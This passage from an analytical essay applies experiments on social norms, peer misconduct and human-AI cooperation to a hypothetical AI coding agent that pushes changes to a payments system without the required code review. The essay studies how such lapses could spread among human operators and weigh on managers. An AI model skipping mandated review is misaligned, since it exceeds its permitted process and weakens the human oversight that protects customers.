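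Seeing peers break the rule also changed what people thought others would accept. About 490 people rated how socially appropriate most others would consider waiting and jumping, and earned bonuses for matching another rater's answer. Without peers, about 90% rated jumping as inappropriate. After seeing six peers jump, 42% rated it as at least somewhat appropriate. Even one rule-breaker made the ratings more lenient. However, at least 87% still rated waiting as appropriate after seeing six people jump.

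Descriptive and normative beliefs are therefore hard to separate. An operator who watches unreviewed changes go live may come to think that colleagues wouldn't much mind another one, while still believing that those colleagues admire people who wait for review. The operator could then break the review rule with less embarrassment while continuing to praise it.

### When breaking the rule hurts someone or carries a penalty

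Code review exists because unreviewed changes can do harm, and engineers who skip it may face consequences. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, Gächter and colleagues added harm to others and a risk of punishment to the traffic light task. In one version, the Red Cross received a dollar if the participant waited and nothing if the participant jumped the light. Two more versions kept the donation and added a random inspection, which gave participants who jumped the light either a 10% or a 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the task.

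| Version | Share who followed the rule | Share who would follow it whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 55% | 27% |
| Jumping costs a charity $1 | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a penalty | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of a penalty | 78% | 57% |

The weak penalty barely increased compliance, which makes sense financially. With a 10% chance of losing everything, jumping still earned about 77 cents on average, more than twice the 35 cents for waiting. With a 90% chance, jumping earned less than nine cents on average, yet 22% of people still jumped.

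The last column matters most for the argument about AI agents, because people who comply unconditionally follow the rule even when others break it. Their share rose by 12 points when a charity stood to lose. Other people's behaviour also seemed to matter less. In the basic task, compliance was an estimated 24 points higher when everyone else complied than when nobody else did. With the charity involved, the difference was about 12 points, although Gächter and colleagues could not quite rule out chance as the reason for the drop. The effect of other people's disapproval also roughly halved, and that change was statistically significant.

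This supports the objection to premise 2, that operators who understand what review protects have their own reasons to keep doing it. But the participants in this experiment knew that jumping the light would cost the charity a dollar every time, whereas skipping review usually harms nobody and occasionally takes down the payments system. An operator who thinks only about the usual case may treat review much like the pointless rule in the basic task. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of seeing a real peer do something harmful, because its estimates come from people saying what they would do if others complied or didn't.

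### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

People might discount the example of a colleague unlike themselves, such as an AI agent. Bicchieri and colleagues tested this idea among humans, with 7,033 participants and a new exercise called the Y task. Participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid a dollar and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the branch that paid less. Nobody had to wait, so impatience could not explain why people broke the rule.

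Before choosing, each participant saw how seven earlier participants had behaved. Either all seven had followed the rule or exactly one had broken it. Compliance was 60.2% when all seven complied and 54.5% when one didn't. This result is the clearest evidence that a single rule-breaker in a mostly compliant group lowers compliance, because each version of the experiment had about 700 participants and the drop appeared in all six planned comparisons.

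Bicchieri and colleagues also varied whether the rule-breaker came from the participant's own group (the ingroup) or the other group (the outgroup). They grouped people by whether they saw the dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot study, people dividing a dollar between two strangers favoured their own dress group about as much as other people favoured their own political party.

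The experiment did not find the expected difference between ingroup and outgroup rule-breakers. One rule-breaker lowered compliance by 8 points when all seven peers belonged to the participant's own group and by 5.6 points when all seven were outsiders, a gap well within chance. Differences between rule-breakers in the same mixed groups were even smaller. When participants saw six ingroup members and one outsider, 56.2% complied if an ingroup member broke the rule and 57.1% if the outsider did. With roughly 700 people in each version, the margin of error for such a comparison is about five points, so the experiment rules out a large effect of group identity but not a modest one.

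Self-categorization theory, by contrast, holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, so they adopt the habits of their own groups and avoid those of rival groups. On this view, seeing an outsider break a rule might even make other people more likely to follow it.

Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms of people with opposing political or social beliefs*, tested the theory with groups that matter more to people than ones based on the colour of a dress. In their first experiment, 264 Americans chose a social issue that mattered to them, such as gun control, and then considered whether to report a bank robber who had given all the money to a poor orphanage. Everyone read that about 60% of the people who agreed with them on their issue had chosen one of the two options. Half also read that about 85% of the people who disagreed with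 them had chosen the other. This extra information moved people towards their opponents' choice, whereas it should have pushed them further towards their own side's if people avoid their opponents' habits. The result is striking, although the dilemma was hypothetical and no money was at stake.

Social distance may matter more for good examples than for bad ones. Bicchieri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on giving to charity and taking from it, in which people followed both good and bad examples from those they felt close to, but only bad examples from those they felt distant from. If an AI agent resembles a distant human peer, only its lapses would influence the operator. The comparison is limited because the outsiders in these experiments were people who faced the same choice as the participants. Those in the Y task also gave up real money if they obeyed, whereas an agent gives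 up nothing by waiting for review.

### An experiment in which bad examples did no harm

*People are conditional rule followers* (Desmet and Engel, 2021) found that people complied more with a rule as more of their group followed it, but did not comply less when they learned that few others did. This seems to contradict the traffic light experiment.

The 120 participants, students in Hamburg, could earn ten cents for each of 48 sliders they moved to the middle of a line. The rule was to move no more than a set number, which was 5, 11, 23, 32 or 41. Participants decided how many sliders to move under each rule, first alone and then in groups of six, or in the reverse order. In the groups, they made a separate decision for each possible number of rule-followers among the other five. According to the study's 2017 preprint, 17% followed the strictest rule when deciding alone and 32% followed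 the most lenient. Compared with when they decided alone, participants were no less likely to comply if nobody else in their group did, and 11.7 percentage points more likely to if all five others did.

One possible explanation is that compliance was already too low to fall much. Two-thirds of the students chose to move all 48 sliders regardless of the rule, and the few who obeyed may have been people who always obey. A follow-up study makes this less convincing. *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* (Engel, 2021) repeated the design with 178 people but told them how many others had broken the rule instead of how many had followed it. About 44% complied when deciding alone, so compliance could have fallen a lot. It was about 56% when everyone else complied and dropped by roughly two percentage points for each additional rule-breaker, but even with five rule-breakers it was about the same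 as when people decided alone.

In both tasks, people complied less as more of their peers broke the rule. When alone, people in the slider task behaved like those in a group where nobody complied, but people in the traffic light task behaved much more like those in a group where everyone did.

Differences in expectations could explain this. People in the traffic light task generally expected a majority to comply, so when they saw peers break the rule, they learned that compliance was lower than they had thought. The slider participants read that the rule was not enforced and that they would earn money for each slider whether or not they followed it. Participants in the traffic light task saw no such statement, and a pop-up box reminded them of the rule just before they started. People who read that a rule is not enforced may well assume that others will ignore it, and so learn nothing when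 others do. Being in a group may also slightly reduce rule-breaking. Engel found that people broke the rule about four points less often once they knew they belonged to a group, even before they learned anything about its members. This could have hidden part of the harm from bad examples in both slider studies.

If this explanation is right, an AI agent that skips review should do little harm in a team that already ignores the review rule. It should do more harm in a team whose members trust one another to follow the rule, because it gives the operator a reason to doubt that trust.

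Engel's study adds two qualifications. First, when four or five others broke the rule, people went further over the limit than they did when deciding alone, although no more of them broke it. The equivalent at work might be an engineer who already skips review for two-line fixes and starts skipping it for larger changes.

Second, the effect depends on the rule. Engel asked another 221 people what they would do in three everyday situations. Seeing one other car speed through a village reduced the share who said they would keep to the limit by about 11 percentage points, and seeing many cars speed reduced it by about another 8. For tax evasion, one evader made almost no difference, and the effect of many was too small to distinguish from chance. Hardly anyone said they would leave litter in a national park, however much litter they saw. These answers are only about imaginary situations, but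 they suggest that seeing others break a rule has the most effect when people already feel tempted to break it and consider the violation fairly ordinary. Skipping review on a small fix late on a Thursday is probably more like speeding than littering.

### From one broken rule to another

An AI agent may skip one procedure and follow the rest. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, studied whether seeing someone break one rule makes people more likely to break a different one. Their participants first saw how an earlier participant had behaved in a task where people reported the number on a marked die and earned more for higher numbers. Some saw an honest report and others saw a lie. They then did one of three tasks themselves:

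| Participant's own task | Broke the rule after seeing honesty | Broke the rule after seeing a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number on a die | 64% | 84% |
| Report which side of a screen has more dots | 52% | 72% |
| Wait at five red lights | 55% | 61% |

Seeing someone lie about a die roll made people about 20 percentage points more likely to lie about a die roll themselves, and increased lying about dots by about as much. The six-point effect on waiting at red lights could easily be chance. A separate group had rated the dice rule as more similar to the dots rule than to the traffic light rule, so the bad example apparently led people to break similar rules but not distant ones.

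In a second experiment, participants reported a die roll themselves before doing the traffic light task, and this time seeing someone else lie did affect whether they stopped at red lights. Those who had seen a lie were more likely to lie about their own roll, and then jumped 79% of the red lights, compared with 61% among those who had seen an honest report. In a further version, the computer filled in the correct number for the participant's roll and allowed no other answer. The difference disappeared, and people jumped 71% of the red lights whichever report they had seen. Seeing a lie seems to have led people to jump more lights by first leading them to lie themselves.

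Goerg and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 99 people hired to enter library data, who didn't know they were being studied. Some began by extracting figures from articles about celebrities accused of evading taxes, while a comparison group only catalogued books. Each desk had a box of 20 pens. Eight of the 25 people who had read about tax evasion took at least one pen, compared with one of the 25 in the comparison group. Two other groups read celebrity biographies, which mentioned tax evasion for only one of the groups. Six of the 24 people in that group took pens, compared with none of the 25 in the other. Reading about tax evasion had no clear effect on how many books people catalogued. Other people had rated the norm of paying taxes as more similar to not stealing than to working hard. The groups were small, but the pattern matches the laboratory results.

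For the payments team, this suggests that an agent that pushes code without review could also weaken the operator's respect for a similar rule, such as getting approval before using a colleague's access rights. A rule about when to shut a process down may seem less related, and would then be less affected. The version with the pre-filled die gives another reason to use technical controls that make review impossible to skip, because an operator who cannot copy the agent's first violation may be less likely to break other rules.

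## Safety procedures at work: what coworkers do and what they approve of

Premise 2 of the argument about AI agents is that safety procedures at work are rules that many people follow only if enough others do. Experiments with on-screen traffic lights can't establish this, because a real procedure differs from a laboratory rule in at least four ways. Each difference gives operators a reason to ignore a colleague's bad example, but also a way for the example to do more damage:

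| At work | Why a bad example might matter less | Why it might matter more |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure has a purpose | Operators know what it protects against | If nothing goes wrong after a lapse, the step looks unnecessary |
| Skipping it can hurt others | Concern for others is a reason to comply whatever colleagues do | The harm is rare and usually falls on strangers |
| Supervisors can punish lapses | The threat applies whatever colleagues do | A colleague who goes unpunished shows that the threat is empty |
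| The same people meet every day | Colleagues can notice a lapse and object | The example is repeated daily, and the one person who still waits looks slow |

Adding a charity's loss and a likely penalty to the traffic light task made more people comply unconditionally, which supports the middle column. But the threat of punishment at work is often weak. EHS Today's *Why are Workers Silent About Safety Risks?* reports a survey of 503 blue-collar workers by TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment. In that survey, 38% said they had seen a coworker repeatedly break safety rules without being disciplined.

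### Hand washing in hospitals

Hand washing resembles code review in that it takes time, everyone involved knows what it is for, and much of the benefit goes to somebody else. In *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003) observed staff at a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building. Observers followed staff into patients' rooms and recorded 721 events that called for hand washing afterward, such as touching a patient or removing gloves.

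Staff washed their hands 36% of the time. When a higher-ranking person in the room did not wash, they washed on only 12 of 89 occasions (13%), compared with 39% of all other occasions. Lankford and colleagues also compared each kind of company with entering a room alone:

| Who else was in the room | Odds ratio for washing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A peer who washed | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
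| A higher-ranking person who washed | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Only people of lower rank | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| A peer who did not wash | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| A higher-ranking person who did not wash | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The odds are the number of times people wash for each time they don't. If someone washes 40% of the time when alone, an odds ratio of 0.2 would reduce this to about 12%.

This pattern resembles the results of the traffic light task, where bad examples lowered compliance and good ones added almost nothing. But people who enter a room together usually share a task and a schedule, so a senior doctor and a nurse on a rushed ward round may both skip washing because they are short of time, without either copying the other. In the third row of the table, the highest-ranking people in a room also seemed to wash less than people who came in alone, even though they had no senior to copy.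 This hints at shared circumstances, although chance could explain the difference. After Lankford and colleagues adjusted for glove use, the type of contact and the building, people with a peer or senior who didn't wash still had much lower odds of washing (an odds ratio of 0.4). They could not adjust for how rushed people were.

The Chicago data also suggest that people are less likely to follow a procedure when it mainly protects others. Staff washed their hands 8.5% of the time before contact with a patient, when washing mainly protects the patient, and 36% of the time afterwards, when it also protects the staff. Lankford and colleagues suggest that staff wash more when they feel personally at risk. Code review is more like washing before contact, because it mainly benefits customers. Convenience did not help much either. The new building had a sink in every patient's room, but compliance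 there was 23%, compared with 53% in the old building.

In *Do Peer Effects Improve Hand Hygiene Adherence among Healthcare Workers?*, Monsalve, Pemmaraju and colleagues (2014) used electronic badges and sensors instead of human observers to track staff in a 20-bed intensive care unit in Iowa for ten days. They recorded whether each person used the alcohol dispenser outside a patient's room when entering or leaving. Across 47,694 opportunities, people cleaned their hands 21% of the time when alone and 28% when colleagues were nearby. Compliance rose with the number of colleagues nearby, but each additional one made less difference.

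The sensors measured who was nearby, but the analysis did not include whether those colleagues had cleaned their own hands. Most of the time they probably hadn't, since the unit's overall rate was 27%. If people copied what they saw, having colleagues nearby should have done little to improve hand hygiene. A more likely explanation is that people behave better when someone might notice, which has more to do with approval than with example. Sicker patients might also explain the association, by attracting both more staff and more careful hygiene, but it remained when Monsalve and colleagues compared moments involving the same worker or the same room.

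Lankford and colleagues found no such benefit from being accompanied, perhaps because a researcher was always watching, even when a nurse entered a room alone.

These findings suggest that an AI agent could weaken a safety procedure even if it always followed the procedure. An operator who used to work beside four people and now works mostly with an agent has fewer people around to notice a skipped review, and so might skip reviews more often. An experiment on whether an agent's bad example affects operators would need to keep the number of human onlookers constant. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of having fewer onlookers for the effect of the example.

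### Surveys of conduct and approval

Some researchers ask workers what they believe about their colleagues, because watching people wash their hands doesn't reveal it. In *The "is" and the "ought"*, Fugas, Melia and Silva (2011) surveyed 132 workers at a passenger transport company twice. They asked separately what coworkers and supervisors did and what they approved of. Workers who said in the first survey that their coworkers behaved safely reported more proactive safety practices of their own in the second. The strength of this link depended on how much workers agreed about what supervisors approved of.

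Proactive safety means going beyond the rules, for example by pointing out a hazard, whereas code review is a matter of compliance. Different people may influence the two kinds of behaviour. In another survey by the same team, of 356 transport workers, coworkers' conduct was linked to proactive behaviour, and supervisors' approval was linked to compliance. Similarly, *Safety performance behaviors of hospital nurses*, a 2025 study, found that coworkers' support strengthened the link between nurses' motivation and their voluntary safety activities, but not the link between motivation and compliance. One explanation in the study is that peers have less influence on compliance because formal systems already govern it strictly.

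If so, an operator deciding whether to wait for review would pay more attention to the manager than to the agent. But the operator can partly infer the manager's views from what the agent is allowed to do.

Construction workers seem to copy one another's safety violations. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) is a survey of 345 construction workers in China. It distinguishes routine violations, which are habitual short cuts that save time or effort, from situational violations, which happen because circumstances make the rule hard to follow, as when no protective equipment is available. Workers' own violations were more closely related to their coworkers' routine violations than to their coworkers' situational ones.

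This is plausible because a colleague who leaves an available harness unused suggests that harnesses don't matter, while a colleague who works without one when none is available reveals little about whether they do. An agent that pushes every change without review commits routine violations. An operator who has a fix ready after the only reviewer has gone home faces a situational obstacle, and the agent's habit could make it easier to treat that obstacle as a good enough excuse for skipping review.

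Surveys like this one cannot show who influenced whom. The construction workers described their own behaviour and their coworkers' in the same questionnaire, and someone who often breaks rules may exaggerate how often others do. Surveying people twice, as Fugas and colleagues did, at least establishes that the belief about coworkers came before the reported behaviour. Even then, something else, such as a careful manager, could explain both.

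### Misconduct among financial advisers

Coworkers can behave alike because they influence one another, because they chose to work with people like themselves, or because they face the same pressures. To isolate influence, a researcher needs something that changes who people work with but nothing else relevant. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers between American financial advisory firms for this purpose in *Is Fraud Contagious?*.

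Suppose a firm with branches in Boston and Chicago merges with another firm that has branches in both cities. The first firm's Boston advisers get new colleagues with a history of misconduct, while its Chicago advisers get new colleagues with clean records. Neither group chose its new colleagues, and both went through the same merger. If misconduct then rises more in the Boston group than in the Chicago group, the new colleagues are a likely cause.

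Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if their new coworkers had a history of it. They counted only misconduct, such as unauthorised trading or lying about an investment, that ended in a substantiated customer complaint. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's 2015 working paper covered 483 mergers and estimated the increase at 38%. In that paper, 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, so an increase of this size amounts to roughly six more offenders per thousand advisers.

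The working paper tested several other explanations:

- **Lax supervisors.** The result barely changed when the analysis took account of supervisors' own misconduct, or left supervisors out.
- **Weak controls at the branch.** A branch that absorbs another probably keeps its own controls, so weak controls should mainly affect the advisers who move in. The effect was similar for advisers from both firms.
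- **Local conditions.** The result held when the comparison was between branches of the same firm in the same county.
- **Chance.** Dimmock and colleagues randomly reassigned advisers to branches 5,000 times. The real estimate was more than twice the largest that came from any of these random assignments.

This is the best causal evidence that bad conduct spreads between coworkers in a real workplace, but it assumes that firms don't choose merger partners because of misconduct at particular branches. It also doesn't show that advisers were copying a norm. Dimmock and colleagues point out that new coworkers can teach an adviser how to cheat and avoid detection, as well as what the branch considers normal. An AI agent might similarly show an operator a technique, such as which command skips the review queue. This would matter most where the operator didn't already know one.

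The effect was also somewhat stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when the new colleagues came from the larger branch, although the evidence for these differences was weaker. But in the Y task, it made little difference whether a rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group. If similarity matters in real workplaces, operators will probably copy an AI agent less than they copy a person.

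In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through peer effects. They add that honest employees rarely improve the behavior of dishonest ones. If the agent's example spread in the same way, the harm from its lapses would include the harm from some lapses that people commit later.

However, bad conduct doesn't spread in every workplace. In *Is police misconduct contagious?*, Simpson and Kirk used records of more than 1.1 million emergency calls in Dallas to work out which officers had worked together, and found no evidence that misconduct spread among them. In London, by contrast, police officers who moved to groups with more past misconduct later committed more themselves.

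### How a lapse becomes the standard

People can also gradually stop following a safety procedure when nobody sets a bad example. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with damaged O-rings for years, and concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly taken a risk and broken the agency's own rules.

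Vaughan began her research expecting to confirm this, but found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every later flight up to the Challenger launch. The commission thought the managers had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA, however, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document showing that the review had taken place.

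According to Vaughan, the standard for acceptable O-ring damage slipped in small steps, in "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for flying with similar damage, and over the years they accepted increasing damage. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had produced many of the earlier risk assessments.

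The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the process to Russian roulette, in that NASA kept flying because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan disagrees, arguing that engineering analysis, as well as past success, had convinced people that flying was safe. The warning signs were also hard to read, because flights with damage alternated with flights without it, and frequent damage came to seem routine. Engineers might argue about the risks for a day at the lowest level of review, but the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them.

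When a lapse becomes normal, people change their minds about what is dangerous, usually after a long run of lapses without consequences. Someone who copies a peer, by contrast, changes their mind about what other people do, and may do so within a day. A lapse can also become normal for someone who works alone, and the official rule can change to allow it.

Normalization and copying reinforce each other when newcomers arrive. In interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospital staff, one participant described a clinician who had found the process for requesting blood for transfusion "looser" than at other hospitals. After a while, the clinician accepted it as how things worked there. Whatever had first made the process looser, the clinician's colleagues were by then setting the example.

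An AI agent could speed up normalization because it produces uneventful lapses so quickly. Suppose that one in every 2,000 unreviewed changes takes down the payments system. An engineer who skips one review a month would need about 167 years to make 2,000 such changes. An agent that pushes 60 unreviewed changes a week makes 600 in ten weeks, and the chance that none of them causes an outage is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^600 ≈ 74%

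The operator would probably see ten quiet weeks and 600 apparent successes. But if one change in 200 caused an outage, a run this good would still have about a 5% chance of happening, so the record cannot rule out a failure rate that would bring down the payments system every few weeks. The agent's record is also weak evidence about the operator's own changes, which may be larger or less well tested.

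The operator here may trust the agent no more than before, but has stopped believing that review prevents anything. This differs from automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because they trust it.

Vaughan's account is a detailed history of one organisation, so it cannot measure how much past success contributed compared with tight budgets, tight schedules and the way information reached senior managers. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the official report on the accident echoed the Challenger findings. Vaughan served on the board that wrote it, so the report isn't fully independent support for her theory.

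### When people do what they condemn

In *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, a 2025 survey of Finnish intensive care staff, 95% of about 800 nurses and physicians said hand hygiene was important in their unit. Yet the sensors in Iowa recorded hand hygiene at only about a quarter of opportunities. The two studies covered different hospitals and used different measures, but a procedure can have strong support and weak compliance at the same time. An AI agent that often skips review could create the same situation in a software team, with most changes bypassing a step that every engineer supports.

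Littering is the classic example of something common that most people condemn. In their parking garage experiment, Cialdini and colleagues varied whether drivers saw somebody drop a flyer as well as whether the garage was clean:

| State of the garage | Drivers who littered after seeing nobody litter | Drivers who littered after seeing someone litter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

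The same act seemed to have opposite effects depending on the state of the garage. The result in the clean garage fits the idea that one conspicuous lapse can remind a careful team of its norm. However, the drop from 14% to 6% is a difference of only a few drivers and could easily be chance.

Bergquist and colleagues (2021) later repeated the littering research and again found that people littered more in dirty places. They also found that even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more. In both the traffic light task and the Y task, one rule-breaker among otherwise compliant peers reduced compliance. The reminder effect is therefore a poor reason to tolerate an agent that skips review.

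A warning meant to make a behaviour seem serious can encourage it by making it seem normal. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park sometimes take pieces of fossilised wood home. Cialdini and other researchers placed marked pieces along the paths and tested different signs. One sign said that many past visitors had taken wood and changed the state of the forest. Another asked visitors not to take any. Visitors stole about 8% of the marked pieces when the first sign was up and less than 2% when the second was.

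In *Do the right thing: but only if others do so* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao tested how people act when what others do conflicts with what others approve of. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They told players what other people had done, what other people thought one should do, or both. When most people approved of sharing fairly but acted selfishly, players' choices followed their beliefs about what others did. Once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for those beliefs, players' beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect.

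This suggests that disapproval does little to counter a bad example, but other experiments suggest the opposite. In Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren's *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (1993), drawing people's attention to disapproval of littering reduced littering in both clean and dirty places. It worked even when people received the reminder in one place and had the chance to litter in another. Drawing attention to what people usually do had a much narrower effect. In the traffic light task, beliefs about disapproval mattered nearly as much as beliefs about conduct.

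Part of the disagreement may come from how much people give up by doing the right thing. Holding on to a flyer takes almost no effort, so a reminder is enough, whereas sharing money fairly can cost a player half of it. If this is right, disapproval should work better when review takes ten minutes than when it takes an afternoon. The dictator game also had no explicit rule and nobody in charge, whereas a manager can state a rule and enforce it.

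### What a manager can say about the agent's lapse

Suppose the payments team's manager writes to everyone, "The agent pushed 60 changes without review last week. This was wrong." The message would be most useful to an operator who had seen the agent's permissions and concluded that management didn't mind. It would correct that belief, and supervisors' approval seems to be closely linked to compliance. An operator who already knew that management disapproved would learn little from it.

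The same message could do harm in the way the first Petrified Forest sign did, because it tells any engineers who hadn't noticed the agent's pushes that most of the week's changes skipped review. A safer message would describe what people do, provided this is true: "All five engineers sent every change to review last week, and the agent must do the same." This wording applies the rule to the agent while presenting review as the team's normal practice.

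The timing of a reminder also matters. In three experiments with 552 adults, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it. A message sent on Monday may therefore have little influence on a deployment late on Thursday. A reminder on the deployment screen would reach operators when they are tempted to skip a procedure, but they may stop noticing it if it appears every time.

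Coworkers can also show disapproval through what they do. In one of the 1993 littering experiments, Reno and colleagues had someone pick up litter in front of participants. Similarly, an engineer on the payments team who finds an unreviewed change by the agent could review it and reverse it if it fails review. This would show everyone that somebody cared enough to fix the lapse.

If an operator has come to see review as pointless after 600 unreviewed changes caused no visible trouble, a statement won't change their mind. They need evidence that review catches problems, such as a record of the faults reviewers found last month or of near misses among the changes that skipped review. If the manager has no such evidence, the operator may have a fair point about two-line fixes, and the team may need a different rule for them.

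The manager must also act on the statement. If the agent can still push without review a week later, the operator has good reason to doubt it. Removing that permission supports the statement and stops the agent from setting a bad example. Blaming misconfigured access controls, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, might also encourage engineers to see an agent's lapse as an equipment fault rather than as evidence of how their colleagues work.

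## Whether people treat an AI group member's conduct like a person's

Premise 3 assumes that operators count an AI agent's conduct as part of what "others" do. Several recent experiments test parts of this assumption. In all of them, participants' choices affected how much money they earned, so the experiments measured behavior, not just opinions about AI.

### Two predictions about machines in groups

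One line of research predicts that people will respond to an AI agent much as they would to a colleague. In experiments in the 1990s, people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even when they knew they were using a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe this view, known as "computers are social actors", as the foundation for later research on how people interact with AI.

Other research predicts that people will discount the agent's conduct because they feel they owe machines less. Studies have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human, a gap called the machine penalty. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication. In these games, people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperate less themselves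 and feel less guilty about exploiting it. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes brain-imaging studies with consistent results. People who play against a machine show less activity in a region associated with working out what others think, and they respond less emotionally to unfair offers from a machine. If operators likewise don't consider what the agent "thinks" of code review, they are unlikely to conclude from its lapses that review is pointless.

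The two predictions are easy to confuse, because a machine partner could change people's behaviour in two ways. A simple equation separates them:

contribution = a + b × (what the others contribute)

Here, a is what a person gives even if the others give nothing, and b is how closely the person follows the others. Someone with a = 4 and b = 0.5 gives 14 tokens when the others give 20, and 4 tokens when they give none. If working with machines lowers a to 2, this person gives 12 or 2 tokens, which is less generous, but a bad example still reduces their giving by 10 tokens. If working with machines lowers b to 0.25 instead, they give 9 or 4 tokens, and a bad example reduces their giving by only 5.

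Premise 3 depends on b. A lower a would make operators less careful beside any AI agent, however well it behaved, whereas a lower b would make the agent's behaviour, good or bad, matter less. Yasseri and colleagues draw a similar distinction between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate. They cite a 2019 experiment in which bots drew more cooperation from people than other people did, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partners were bots. Most experiments with machines report average cooperation, which does not separate a from b.

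### One AI among three people

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people who played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each group consisted of three people and one bot. Some participants read that the fourth player was human, and others that it was an AI. Whatever its label, the bot followed one of three strategies:

- give all 100 of its tokens in every round
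- match the group's average contribution from the previous round
- give nothing

The researchers multiplied each group's total contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the four members. Each token contributed therefore cost the giver 0.625 tokens and earned every other member 0.375. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not what any one member had given.

Mutzner and colleagues predicted that people would give less when the bot was labelled as an AI, but found no such effect. Under both labels, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. Those with an AI-labelled member gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more. That interval falls within ±5 tokens, which the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter.

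This range is fairly generous, because five tokens is about 12% of the 41 or so that players typically gave, though only 5% of what they had to spend. The researchers also did not preregister the equivalence test. Their analysis treats participants as independent, although the three people in each group reacted to the same totals, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, the label is unlikely to have had a large effect.

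The bot's strategy is more relevant to the case of an agent that ignores safety procedures. Even a bot that gave nothing for ten rounds did not detectably lower other members' contributions. In the main regression, people grouped with this bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people grouped with the bot that gave everything (95% confidence interval from 4.5 tokens less to 6.7 more).

Participants couldn't see what each group member gave, so they had no individual example to copy. Suppose each of the three people gives 40 tokens and the bot gives nothing. Each person sees a total of 120 and can work out that the other three members gave 80 between them, but can't tell whether one gave nothing or all three gave about 27. This explains the estimate better than the idea that a badly behaved AI agent does no harm. The estimate combines bots with both labels, so it would equally imply that a badly behaved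 person does no harm, which the results of the traffic light task contradict.

Participants also responded only weakly to the totals. The regression appears to mean that when their groupmates' average contribution rose by one token, participants gave about 0.14 tokens more in the next round. Replacing a bot that gives 100 tokens with one that gives nothing lowers the average of a participant's three groupmates by 33 tokens, which should reduce the participant's next contribution by only about five. The experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably. The regression also holds the group's previous contributions constant, so its estimates exclude the main way a free rider could do damage. The simple averages don't have this problem, but they differed little between strategies.

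The experiment therefore shows that the AI label made little difference to how much people gave, but not whether it changed b, the strength of their response to groupmates' contributions. The estimates of b were about equal under both labels (0.14 with an AI and 0.12 without), but the margin of error for the difference was nearly as large as b itself.

Participants' beliefs about norms were also similar under both labels. They rated giving nothing as very inappropriate and giving everything as fairly appropriate, and they guessed their groupmates' average contribution accurately. In the survey, people with an AI-labelled groupmate agreed less that they had aligned their behaviour with what the group expected, but this was one of several questions and the difference could be due to chance. They also saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and most would not have blamed it for the group's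 failures.

Mutzner and colleagues warn that people might respond differently to an AI whose individual behaviour they can see. Their result applies best to a team whose members see only a summary, such as the monthly share of changes that went through review. An operator on such a team would react to that figure without knowing how much of it was due to the agent.

### When every partner seems to be a machine

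*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear machine penalty in a similar game. The 1,988 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. All the players were people, but the researchers told some participants that the other three were machines. Real machines might have played differently from people, so the deception ensured that only participants' beliefs about the other players differed.

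The researchers also varied what participants could see and do after each round. A reward or punishment cost the giver 4 tokens, and the recipient gained 12 from a reward or lost 12 from a punishment.

| What participants could see or do | How much less they gave when the others seemed to be machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
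| See this and reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| See this and punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| See this and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

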